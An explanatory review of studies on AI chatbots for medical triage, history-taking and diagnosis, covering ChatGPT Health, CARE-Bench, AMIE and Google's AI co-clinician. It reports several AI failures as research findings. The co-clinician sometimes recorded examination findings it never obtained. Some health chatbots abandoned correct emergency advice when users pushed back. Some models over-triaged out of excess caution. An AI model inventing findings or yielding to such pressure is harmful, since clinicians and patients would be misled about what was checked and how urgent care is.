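ChatGPT Health didn't send any of the patients who should have stayed at home to an emergency department. When it over-triaged them, it usually advised them to book an appointment. One of these patients was a 24-year-old man who had had a sore throat for three days, with a temperature of 99.5 °F (37.5 °C) and no trouble eating or drinking. When the message included a negative strep test, ChatGPT Health advised him to stay at home in all 16 responses. Without the test result, it told him to see a doctor within 48 hours in 13 of 16 responses, usually to check for strep. The physicians count that as over-triage, but plenty of clinicians would also want a swab.

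The 51.6% that made headlines comes from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes). Ramaswamy and colleagues used two vignettes for each illness, one with measurements and one without, and ran each vignette 16 times, giving 64 responses. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The study also included four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses.

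The asthma errors are still worrying. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used his inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, his blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised, which in an asthma attack suggests that the patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health flagged this as an early warning sign but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, on the grounds that he could still speak in full sentences. It gave this advice in 13 of 16 responses.

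In some test conditions, the patient mentioned that a friend thought it was nothing serious, or passed on a false alarm. In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without, a large odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). But 30 of the 32 shifts with a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted, and only 21 of all 40 shifts, with and without a remark, were towards less urgent care. In clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly lower with a remark (13.4%) than without (17.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. A friend's opinion can therefore sway a borderline recommendation, but there was little evidence in the study that it turned safe advice into dangerous advice.

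ChatGPT Health's suicide safeguard did worse. It was supposed to show a banner for the 988 crisis line, but did so in only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. In a vignette about a man who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms, and in none when it also included normal blood tests.

### The dispute over the format

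OpenAI objected to the study's design. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

The test did not allow the system to ask questions. In the prompt printed in their supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues told the system to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question. The Mount Sinai team defends this design by arguing that it made the test easier, because the vignettes supplied clear clinical information that real patients often leave out.

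Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, so they gave the same 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and remarks, to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 17% of responses. This rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose. When the models received the same rewritten message but had to answer with a letter, they under-triaged in 21% of responses.

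Every miss in the prose answers was advice to see a doctor soon, often the same day. For the diabetic patient without test results, the typical reply was to check blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if they were high or could not be checked. The LLM judges scored this as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale has no level for "today". This gap matters when judging urgent care, which mainly offers same-day treatment. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the answers rated two replies of this kind as appropriate and safe, and did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

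The criticism is strong, but it doesn't rule out problems with the chatbots' advice. The models' answers varied with the format, so some of the difference may lie in the advice itself, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. A conditional plan also protects patients only if they follow it. On the asthma case with measurements, all six models chose the emergency department every time under the original prompt, whereas ChatGPT Health had mostly advised waiting. This suggests that the January system, which ran on a small model (gpt-5-mini), had a real weakness that stronger models don't share.

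The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies and does not belong in the table of 10,000 callers. It comes from only two illnesses, which cannot represent all emergencies, and the product has since changed. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that OpenAI rolled out a new version, Health in ChatGPT, in July 2026. The Mount Sinai researchers plan to test updated versions.

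Outside experts disagree about whether patients should use public chatbots. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, advises patients not to use them for triage and thinks clinicians still do better with real patients. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco told Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, that he encourages patients to use them because the advice is much better than none. They differ partly because Ranji compares chatbots with clinicians, while Wachter compares them with having no one to ask.

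### What later models do

Newer models miss fewer emergencies in most tests, and they now err more often by being too cautious. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric vignettes and found that they under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), always by recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. In 97% of all errors, the chatbots recommended care that was more urgent than necessary. They also reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they missed, so a rule that escalates a case when the model is unsure would have caught none of them.

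On respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. With only 50 responses, ChatGPT-5.5's result is compatible with a true under-triage rate between about 2% and 19%.

Heerschap and colleagues had an LLM rate 10,030 real emergency department records on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. It underestimated the urgency of 13% of cases and overestimated it in 29%. It underestimated 67% of level 1 cases, but rated nearly all of those level 2. That error can change who is treated first in a hospital, but matters less to someone deciding at home whether to go to the emergency department, since both levels mean going. A greater concern for urgent care is that the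 LLM underestimated the urgency for 26% of patients with sudden neurological symptoms.

Giving an LLM rules to follow can make its triage better or worse. When Heerschap and colleagues added a set of triage rules to the LLM's instructions, under-triage rose to 30%. Janiszewski and colleagues had their system follow the guidelines that telephone nurses use, question by question. Over-triage fell to 2% or less, compared with up to 50% for LLMs working without the guidelines, and under-triage stayed low.

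The trade-off between the two errors is clearest in CARE-Bench, a test that Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, built from medical dialogues and patients' questions. With a short instruction to be brief and safe, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of the cases that needed urgent care and wrongly called 16.5% of the others urgent. For Claude Opus 4.7 the rates were 13.7% and 8.3%, and for Gemini Pro 37.3% and 6.0%. Among the 10,000 callers, those rates would mean:

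- GPT-5.5 misses 10 emergencies and sends 1,634 other people.
- Claude Opus 4.7 misses 14 and sends 822.
- Gemini Pro misses 37 and sends 594.

These figures are rough. The test had only 51 urgent cases, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is two cases. Hua and colleagues also count same-day care as urgent, so not everyone the models flag would go to an emergency department. Still, GPT-5.5 would send about 800 more people for urgent care than Claude Opus 4.7 to catch four more emergencies.

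### Whether a conversation would fix it

OpenAI's argument implies that chatbots would triage better if they could ask questions. CARE-Bench tested whether they would ask by revealing each case in stages, at some of which the right response is to request more information before recommending anything. In Hua and colleagues' example, a user writes only that they feel dizzy, which could mean a skipped meal or a stroke, and a few questions would distinguish the two. When the 11 models should have asked for missing facts as the main next step, only 19% of their responses did so, or 33.5% with the short instruction. Most often the models went straight to recommending a non-urgent appointment. Their accuracy was 58% across all stages and 74% at the final one, when they had all the information, so OpenAI has a point that testing them on a single incomplete message understates their ability.

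A longer conversation gives the patient a chance to talk the chatbot out of its advice. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested three health chatbots, in South Africa, Kenya and India, with simulated users who had the language and practical constraints of the people each service was for. The chatbots correctly recognised emergencies but backed down as the conversation went on. The developers fixed the problem before releasing the revised chatbots or expanding the ones already in use. Single-message tests cannot detect this failure, and it could raise user satisfaction scores, because a patient who doesn't want to go to hospital may be pleased to hear that it can wait.

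## Taking the history and examining the patient

Clinicians diagnose from the patient's account, a physical examination, and tests, and the patient's account usually contributes the most. In *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*, Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975) had physicians write down a diagnosis for each outpatient after reading the referral letter, after taking the history, and after the physical examination. They then compared these with the final diagnosis. *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?* (Benseñor, 2003) reports that the history settled 82.5% of the 80 cases, and the examination and laboratory tests settled 8.75% each. Later studies that Benseñor cites put the history's share at 76% and 56%.

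A system that only talks to patients could therefore, in principle, make most diagnoses. But trained doctors took those histories, and another doctor had already seen and referred the patients. Even a doctor whose diagnosis after the history is right four times in five needs an examination or a test to find out which diagnoses are wrong.

### When members of the public ask the chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested how well people assess a medical problem without a trained questioner. The Oxford researchers gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten invented medical scenarios each to act out. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service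 (NHS) website. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 64.7% |
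| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the three | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | under half | about 43% |

The last row is approximate. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts the control group's rate at no more than about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, and 43% is the average for all participants. Chatbot users were therefore worse than the control group at working out what might be wrong, and no better at deciding what to do about it.

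Information was lost in both directions between participants and chatbots. GPT-4o named a relevant condition almost every time it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Participants often left the right condition out of their final answers even when the chatbot had mentioned it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. In participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestion.

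The researchers read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16, the first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two people given the scenario for a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how quickly the headache began. Even without that detail, the advice to lie down was poor, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can mean meningitis.

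Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. One said they trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The gap between the models alone and the people using them is probably somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The data also date from August to October 2024, and today's models are far stronger. The participants were acting, so they weren't frightened or in pain, and they could copy details from a written scenario, which should have made the task easier. On the other hand, real patients can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover and have more reason to take the model's answer seriously.

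The experiment described in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* supports the concern that benchmarks supply facts a patient may leave out, which *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the "preformulation gap". Rebecca Payne, the study's lead doctor, concludes that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician", but the experiment can't support so broad a claim about the systems of late 2026.

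Simulated patients have not been a reliable substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with GPT-4o playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. Their performance on a given scenario also did not predict how well people did on it. Newer simulators may be more lifelike, but researchers would have to check them against real patients.

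### Leading the interview

An ordinary chatbot answers the message it receives. A clinician treats the first message as a starting point and asks for the rest. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested how much this matters with people who had real symptoms. They offered a Google system to Fitbit users in the United States and randomly assigned 13,917 of them to one of five versions:

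- One behaved like a normal chatbot and let the user lead.
- Two worked from the questions that medical students learn to ask: where the symptom is, when it began, how bad it is, what it feels like, whether it comes and goes, and what makes it better or worse. One asked them all, and the other could skip any that didn't apply.
- Two chose their own questions but had to keep the conversation going for several turns.

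Some participants later reported what a clinician had diagnosed. On average, the four interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate than the normal chatbot at including that diagnosis in their top five suggestions. The versions with standard questions reached 77.5% accuracy and those that chose their own reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from asking questions at all, and a fixed list works about as well as letting the chatbot choose. That is encouraging because a fixed list is easy to add to any chatbot. Only 1,228 people reported a diagnosis, and some may have misremembered it or been misdiagnosed.

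People don't seem to mind an AI asking them questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) had 130 people discuss their own health concerns with an ordinary version of Gemini and with one trained to ask for context first, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the version that asked for context as more helpful and better tailored to them. These ratings don't show that its answers were right, but people annoyed by the questions would leave before giving the system the facts.

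*MedRoundsQA* (2026) examined 943 failed consultations by three models from 2024 and 2025. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers thought decisive, such as whether breathlessness gets worse when the patient lies flat, which points to heart failure. In another 40%, the model had enough information but hedged or gave only general advice about further tests.

*AIPatient Arena* (2026) tested newer models on simulated patients. The most common gap was past medical history, which nearly all the models failed on in more than 90% of interviews. Missing this history might not matter for a healthy 30-year-old with a sore throat, but it would matter a great deal if the patient had a transplanted kidney or took a drug that weakens the immune system.

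### How AMIE conducts an interview

AMIE, the Google system that patients used before urgent care appointments in Boston, is an example of how developers can build questioning into an AI system. Brodeur and colleagues gave the underlying model, Gemini 2.5, instructions for each stage of the consultation and an internal record that it updates during the conversation, but no extra medical training. The record contains a summary of the patient so far, a working differential diagnosis, the information still missing, and a draft plan.

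The list of missing information is the most important difference from an ordinary chatbot, because it prompts the system to ask questions. If the woman with the sore throat were talking to AMIE, the record might start with viral infection, strep and glandular fever as possible diagnoses, and list cough, contact with small children and trouble swallowing as unknown. If she then said she had no cough, strep would move up the list of diagnoses, and AMIE would choose its next question from the remaining unknowns.

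The interview has five phases:

1. Intake. AMIE greets the patient, asks for basic details and finds out the main complaint. This is less trivial than it sounds. In two of the Boston chats, the patient wanted to discuss something other than the reason recorded for the visit, and the researchers had to exclude both because the real concerns involved pregnancy and mental health.
2. History. It asks about the symptoms and relevant background, choosing each question from its current diagnoses and the gaps in the record.
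3. Diagnostic validation. It asks the questions that would separate the remaining possibilities, then summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it.
4. Assessment. It offers possible diagnoses and next steps.
5. Wrap-up. It checks that the patient has understood and answers further questions, sometimes changing its assessment in response.

The summary in the third phase guards against a mistake that Bean and colleagues saw, in which a chatbot gave too much weight to one unimportant phrase in the user's message. The summary can't help when patients later give a different account, as some did to the physicians in the Cedars-Sinai study.

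The structure seems to work, at least for patients like those in Boston, since the physicians who rated the transcripts judged the past medical history inadequate in only 2 of 98. The supervising physicians noticed that older people took longer, partly because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and drugs to list, so it would be slower in a clinic with older patients. AMIE also worked from text alone and couldn't see the medical record, hear a hoarse voice or look at a rash.

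### Adding a voice and a camera

Google has since built AI co-clinician, which can see and hear the patient during a spoken consultation over a video link. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, May 2026) describes how the system divides the work between two models. The Talker speaks with the patient and responds quickly, while the Clinical Planner follows the conversation, keeps track of what is still unknown and directs the Talker's next question or examination step.

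The researchers tested it in 120 simulated telehealth visits, with 30 in each of four arms: AI co-clinician, the same system without the planner, OpenAI's voice model GPT-Realtime, and a group of three primary care physicians. Ten resident physicians acted as patients in 20 scenarios, such as asthma, shingles and unstable angina. After each visit, the resident marked the consultation against a checklist written for that scenario. The table shows the percentage of available points.

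| | AI co-clinician | Physicians | GPT-Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 91.7 | 91.7 | 55.0 |
| History taking | 80.0 | 93.4 | 48.3 |
| Clinical reasoning | 75.0 | 90.0 | 38.3 |
| Communication and counselling | 75.0 | 91.7 | 35.0 |
| Treatment | 69.2 | 88.3 | 43.3 |
| Red flags | 66.7 | 86.7 | 20.0 |
| Physical examination | 51.5 | 73.2 | 17.8 |
| Overall | 68.8 | 85.3 | 34.8 |

AI co-clinician equalled the physicians only on triage. That result is one of the less reliable ones, because when two actors played the same scenario, their rankings of the contestants agreed less on triage than on any other part of the checklist. The system also did worse than the physicians on red flags, which is more worrying. In the depression case, for example, it didn't properly ask about self-harm. On a separate scale for how well the doctor drew out the past medical history, it scored 39.2 and the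 physicians scored 92.5. *AIPatient Arena* found the same weakness.

Without the planner, the overall score fell from 68.8 to 25.2, below GPT-Realtime's. The voice and camera evidently helped little without something directing the interview.

The comparison has flaws that bias the results in different directions. The actors knew whether they were talking to a physician or an AI, but not which AI. The August 2025 version of GPT-Realtime can't process continuous video and had to request still images, which gave the researchers' own system an advantage. The physicians were academic specialists who knew they were being graded, and they probably did better than they would on a normal day. Real patients would also be much harder to examine than resident physicians, who know what an examination is for.

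Even so, the system guided some real examinations over video:

- It watched a patient use an asthma inhaler, noticed that he hadn't shaken it and was holding it too far from his mouth, and coached him through the correct technique.
- It had a patient with supposed back pain raise an arm in a position that tests one of the shoulder tendons, which revealed an injured shoulder.
- It had a patient press under the right ribs while breathing in. The patient's breath caught, which suggests an inflamed gallbladder.
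- It spotted lesions on a patient's knuckles and asked the patient to stand up from a chair, to check for the muscle weakness that goes with one rare disease.

It also made mistakes that no physician would make. While testing eye movements, it told the patient to follow its finger. In the pancreatitis case, the patient pointed to the navel, but the system took the pain to be higher up and then asked the wrong questions.

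Most seriously, it sometimes reported findings it had never obtained, including what the patient's chest sounded like. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion", meaning that the system fills in the findings expected in a patient with the suspected disease. An invented finding is more dangerous than a missing one, because anyone reading the notes would think that the examination had been done and had confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers recommend that systems label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred, which would be a sensible minimum for any system whose notes a clinician relies on.

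### What still needs touch, an instrument or a test

The physicians, too, did worst on the physical examination, which suggests that part of the problem is the video link. Patients can do a good deal of the examination themselves. *Telemedicine*, a guide for doctors, suggests having them count their heartbeats for a minute with a hand on the chest, or lie down with a piece of paper on the abdomen and count how often it moves. Over video, a doctor can see whether a patient is too breathless to finish a sentence, and can check for a stiff neck by asking the patient to touch chin to chest.

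How much a remote assessment loses depends on the complaint. In *Translating in-person care to telehealth*, researchers scored 31 recorded visits to general practitioners for muscle and joint problems on how easily the tasks would move to telehealth. The average was 7.1 out of 10, and physical examination took up only 10.4% of the time. Children's visits averaged 6.1 in *Translating primary care to telehealth*, and 19 of the 20 included a physical examination. Looking into the ears, nose and throat and listening to the chest did not transfer well, and a large share of urgent care visits depend on those examinations.

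The table lists common urgent complaints, what a conversation can't supply, and the usual ways of getting it.

| Complaint | What is missing | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Sore throat | Tender neck glands, a strep result | A swab at a clinic or laboratory, a photograph of the tonsils |
| Earache | A view of the eardrum | An otoscope, held by a nurse or attached to a phone |
| Cough and fever | Breath sounds, oxygen level, sometimes an X-ray | A home oximeter, a nurse with a stethoscope, imaging |
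| Painful urination | A urine test, sometimes an examination | A home dipstick or a dropped-off sample |
| Abdominal pain | Whether the abdomen is rigid or a hernia is trapped | Usually a clinician's hands, and often blood tests or a scan |
| Twisted ankle | Tenderness over particular bones, an X-ray | The patient pressing on them over video, then imaging if needed |
| New rash | Texture, and whether it fades under pressure | Photographs, pressing a clear glass against the skin |
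| Chest pain | A heart tracing and blood tests | An emergency department |

*Patient safety in remote primary care encounters* (Payne, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) analysed 95 safety incidents in the UK, nearly all involving telephone calls. Its cases, with details changed to protect the patients, show what can happen when clinicians don't examine or test a patient. In one, an out-of-hours service diagnosed an elderly woman with constipation by phone, and a doctor then prescribed laxatives without seeing her. She had a trapped hernia and died in the operating theatre. Another woman, short of breath six weeks after a caesarean, died of a blood clot in the lung, which an oxygen reading might have revealed. A third had repeated courses of antibiotics for painful urination, but nobody examined her or sent a urine sample for culture, and she turned out to have genital herpes.

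Such incidents are extremely rare, and a collection of complaints and legal claims can't show how often they happen. But trained clinicians handled these calls without an oxygen reading or an abdominal examination, and an AI system that interviewed patients perfectly would have lacked them too.

A good decision is sometimes possible without an examination, though. The woman with the sore throat has a fever and no cough, so her Centor score is at least 2 whatever her neck and tonsils are like, and a swab is a reasonable next step at any score from 2 to 4. If she also had a cough, her score could be anywhere from 1 to 3, and she would need an examination to determine whether to take a swab. A well-designed system could ask for an examination only when the result could change the next step.

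Home tests help only if someone asks for the right one and acts on the result. Payne and colleagues describe another case, in which a 73-year-old woman with diabetes rang about throat pain and tiredness. She was told she had a virus and later, when she became breathless, was given an oximeter. She died at home of a heart attack and heart failure. The oximeter measured her oxygen level, but she needed an examination and a heart tracing. Photographs are also limited, because the patient has to know what to photograph, and poor lighting can hide a rash or change its colour.

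Having a nurse or technician with the patient solves most of the problem of examining someone remotely. *The Use of Patient-Facing Teleconsultations in the National Health Service*, a review of earlier research, found that this worked well in hospitals, but concluded that the health service was unlikely to have enough staff because one nursing post in ten was vacant. Walk-in centres are better placed because they already employ people who take temperatures and swab throats. An AI system there could lead the interview and tell an assistant what to check, as long as the assistant was trained to examine an ear or an abdomen reliably. Patients using the same system at home would often still have to go to a clinic.

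## Reaching a diagnosis

On written cases, AI systems now diagnose at least as well as most doctors they have been compared with. There is much less evidence from studies of real patients, and the results of those studies depend heavily on how researchers decide which diagnosis was correct.

### How researchers score a diagnosis

Doctors and AI systems usually answer with a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, so researchers have to choose how far down the list to look. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the first diagnosis is correct, and top-3 accuracy is the share in which one of the first three is correct. The most lenient measure is the share in which the correct diagnosis appears anywhere on the list. Many studies also give credit for diagnoses that are nearly right. On the Bond scale, a list scores 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis and 4 if it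 contains something very close, and researchers usually count both as correct.

What counts as a correct diagnosis can greatly change a study's result. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Its first diagnosis was correct in 52% of cases, and its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78%. The second figure rises to 98% if very close or helpful suggestions also count.

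For the woman with the sore throat, a list of viral infection, strep and glandular fever would probably count as correct under top-3 accuracy whatever she had, but it wouldn't show whether she needs penicillin. Accuracy over the full list matters to a doctor who wants a reminder of what to consider, but a system that prescribes on its own has to choose one diagnosis, so top-1 accuracy is closer to what its patients would experience.

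### Who decides what the patient had

Accuracy also depends on the reference standard. Researchers use three kinds:

- **A test result**, such as a throat culture. This is the firmest standard, but it exists only for patients whom someone decided to test. Tests also make mistakes, as the rapid strep test sometimes does.
- **An expert panel.** Several doctors read the patient's record, ideally including some weeks of follow-up, and agree on the most likely diagnosis. They may see later test results that the first clinician didn't have, but they also rely on what that clinician wrote down. For an invented case, the panel simply decides what the patient has.
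- **The treating doctor's opinion.** This is available for nearly every patient and costs nothing extra, but it assumes that the doctor was right.

Urgent care makes the choice harder because many patients recover before anyone finds out what they had. If a sore throat clears up in four days, the record may say "viral pharyngitis" with nothing to contradict it. A panel reading that record can do little except accept the treating doctor's opinion.

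### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The most informative study of AI diagnosis in urgent care is the AMIE study at a Boston primary care clinic, which Brodeur and colleagues published in March 2026. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits scheduled during the study, which ran from April to November 2025. Of the patients the researchers contacted, 140 agreed by phone to take part, 114 started a conversation with AMIE and 100 completed one. Two of those 100 missed their appointments, so the analysis covered 98 patients.

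Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record, including later test results and specialists' notes, and agreed on a final diagnosis. Two of them then compared that diagnosis with AMIE's list. AMIE had ranked the final diagnosis first in 55 of the 98 cases (56%), in the top three in 73 (75%) and somewhere on the list in 88 (90%).

There are no matching percentages for the clinicians, and their accuracy couldn't be measured in 35 of the cases. In those, the final diagnosis was the clinic's own provisional one, with no test or specialist involved, so the clinicians would have been right by definition.

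The researchers also asked eight other internists to rate AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and management plans. Three of them rated each case without knowing which answers were AMIE's. To hide the source, the researchers cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and had an LLM rewrite both plans in the same format. The raters found the lists equally good in 67 cases, preferred the clinician's in 18 and preferred AMIE's in 13. They found the plans equally good in 47 cases, preferred the clinician's in 26 and preferred AMIE's in 25.

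The raters also scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how many of the 98 received the top score.

| | AMIE | Clinicians | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 59 | 66 | No |
| Plan: appropriateness | 64 | 74 | No |
| Plan: safety | 86 | 87 | No |
| Plan: practicality | 73 | 91 | Yes |
| Plan: cost-effectiveness | 66 | 86 | Yes |

AMIE scored lower for practicality and cost because it couldn't see the patient's record or examine anyone. It therefore kept more possibilities open, which tends to mean more tests. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the comparison favoured the clinicians, who had the record, the examination findings and AMIE's transcript.

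With only 98 patients, a real difference could fail to reach statistical significance. On appropriateness, 17 of AMIE's plans scored 3 or lower, compared with 6 of the clinicians'. The blinding was also imperfect. The raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59%, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with 50% expected by chance.

None of the physicians who watched the conversations live had to stop one. They did step in with a comment on three occasions:

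- One asked about symptoms that might have meant an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have.
- One explained when the patient should seek emergency care.
- One corrected AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future.

A hundred conversations are too few to rule out rarer dangers. Triage staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. None of the participants had to go to an emergency department, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would send a patient there when necessary.

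The participants were a small and unrepresentative share of the clinic's patients. The 100 who finished were equal to about 7% of the urgent visits in the period. Half of the participants were under 50, while people over 60 made more than half of the urgent visits. Participants received $25 for talking to AMIE, and the payment later rose to $50 because recruitment was slow.

A more serious problem is that the clinicians could read AMIE's conversation, including its list of diagnoses, before seeing the patient. Of the 60 surveys returned, 44 came from clinicians who had read the material. In 57% of those 44, the clinician thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. The panel then used the clinicians' notes, among other records, to decide whether AMIE had been right. If a clinician accepted a wrong diagnosis from AMIE and no test contradicted it, the panel would have counted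 AMIE as correct.

Tests confirmed only 46 of the 98 final diagnoses. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for the other 52, as one would expect if it had influenced the clinicians' diagnoses. But the difference could be due to chance, and cases that didn't need testing may also be easier to diagnose. AMIE's high accuracy in the 46 confirmed cases is some reassurance that its overall accuracy doesn't just reflect its influence on the clinicians.

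Halfway through, after 50 conversations, the researchers also replaced AMIE's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because AMIE had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the 56% is an average over two different systems.

The researchers used AMIE's internal record to study how it reached its diagnoses, with an LLM scoring them after each turn. In the 55 conversations that ended with the correct diagnosis ranked first, AMIE was already fairly accurate after the first exchange and improved as it asked more questions. In the other 43, more questions did not improve its accuracy. AMIE's confidence rose in both groups, so a clinician could not have used this confidence to tell which diagnoses to doubt.

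### A reasoning model on emergency department records

The study that included the diagnostic puzzles also tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 76 real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital to which the AMIE clinic belongs. The model and two experienced internists each listed up to five diagnoses per patient three times, first from the triage nurse's notes, then with the emergency physician's assessment and any test results added, and finally with the admission notes as well.

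Two other internists graded the lists without knowing who had written them. Before grading, they read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and settled on the final diagnosis (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the paper). The table shows how often each list included that diagnosis or something very close.

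| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. By admission it was ahead of the better physician by only two patients, and the differences were significant only at the first two stages. The blinding worked much better than in the AMIE study. When guessing whether a list came from the model or a physician, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. However, the graders gave a list the same score only 54% of the time before resolving their disagreements, so scoring involves a good deal of judgment even with the full record.

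This is better evidence than any set of exam questions. The notes were real and untidy, and the reference standard was stronger than in the AMIE study because hospital patients get many more tests. Current AI would probably do better, because o1 is two years old.

The study is weaker evidence about urgent care, because all the patients had been ill enough to be admitted to a general ward or intensive care. A system that readily suggests serious illnesses would do well on such patients, but in a walk-in centre it might send many people with colds for scans. The study couldn't measure that kind of error because it included no patients who went home. The physicians were also internists reading someone else's notes, so the result doesn't show that o1 would outperform an emergency doctor who had spoken to the patient. And o1 itself relied on notes by nurses and doctors who had spoken to the patients.

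Brodeur and colleagues describe the emergency department test as a proof of concept, since the main decisions in that setting are who needs care first, whom to admit and what to do immediately. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release's claim that the model had "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions", because the task was to write a second-opinion list. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, also quoted there, noted that the study did not analyse where or for whom the model failed. An average accuracy of 67% would be much less reassuring if the errors were concentrated among older patients or people who speak little English.

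In 18 teaching cases, o1-preview's list included a median of 92% of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. This was not significantly higher than the share listed by GPT-4, senior doctors or doctors in training.

Two earlier trials led researchers to compare models with doctors directly. In both, researchers gave some doctors GPT-4, expecting it to help, and others only their usual resources. In the first, on diagnosis, doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The second, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested 92 doctors on management decisions between November 2023 and April 2024. Doctors did better with GPT-4 than without it, but no better than GPT-4 alone (41% against 42%). On the same cases, o1-preview later scored 97% for diagnosis and 89% for management.

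### Doctorina against eight physicians

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, September 2026) reported a much larger gap. It tested Doctorina on 150 invented primary care cases in Polish. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Doctorina, one of them as its chief medical officer. Outside clinicians wrote the cases, choosing conditions in proportion to how often they appear in Polish health service data, and three clinicians had to approve each case.

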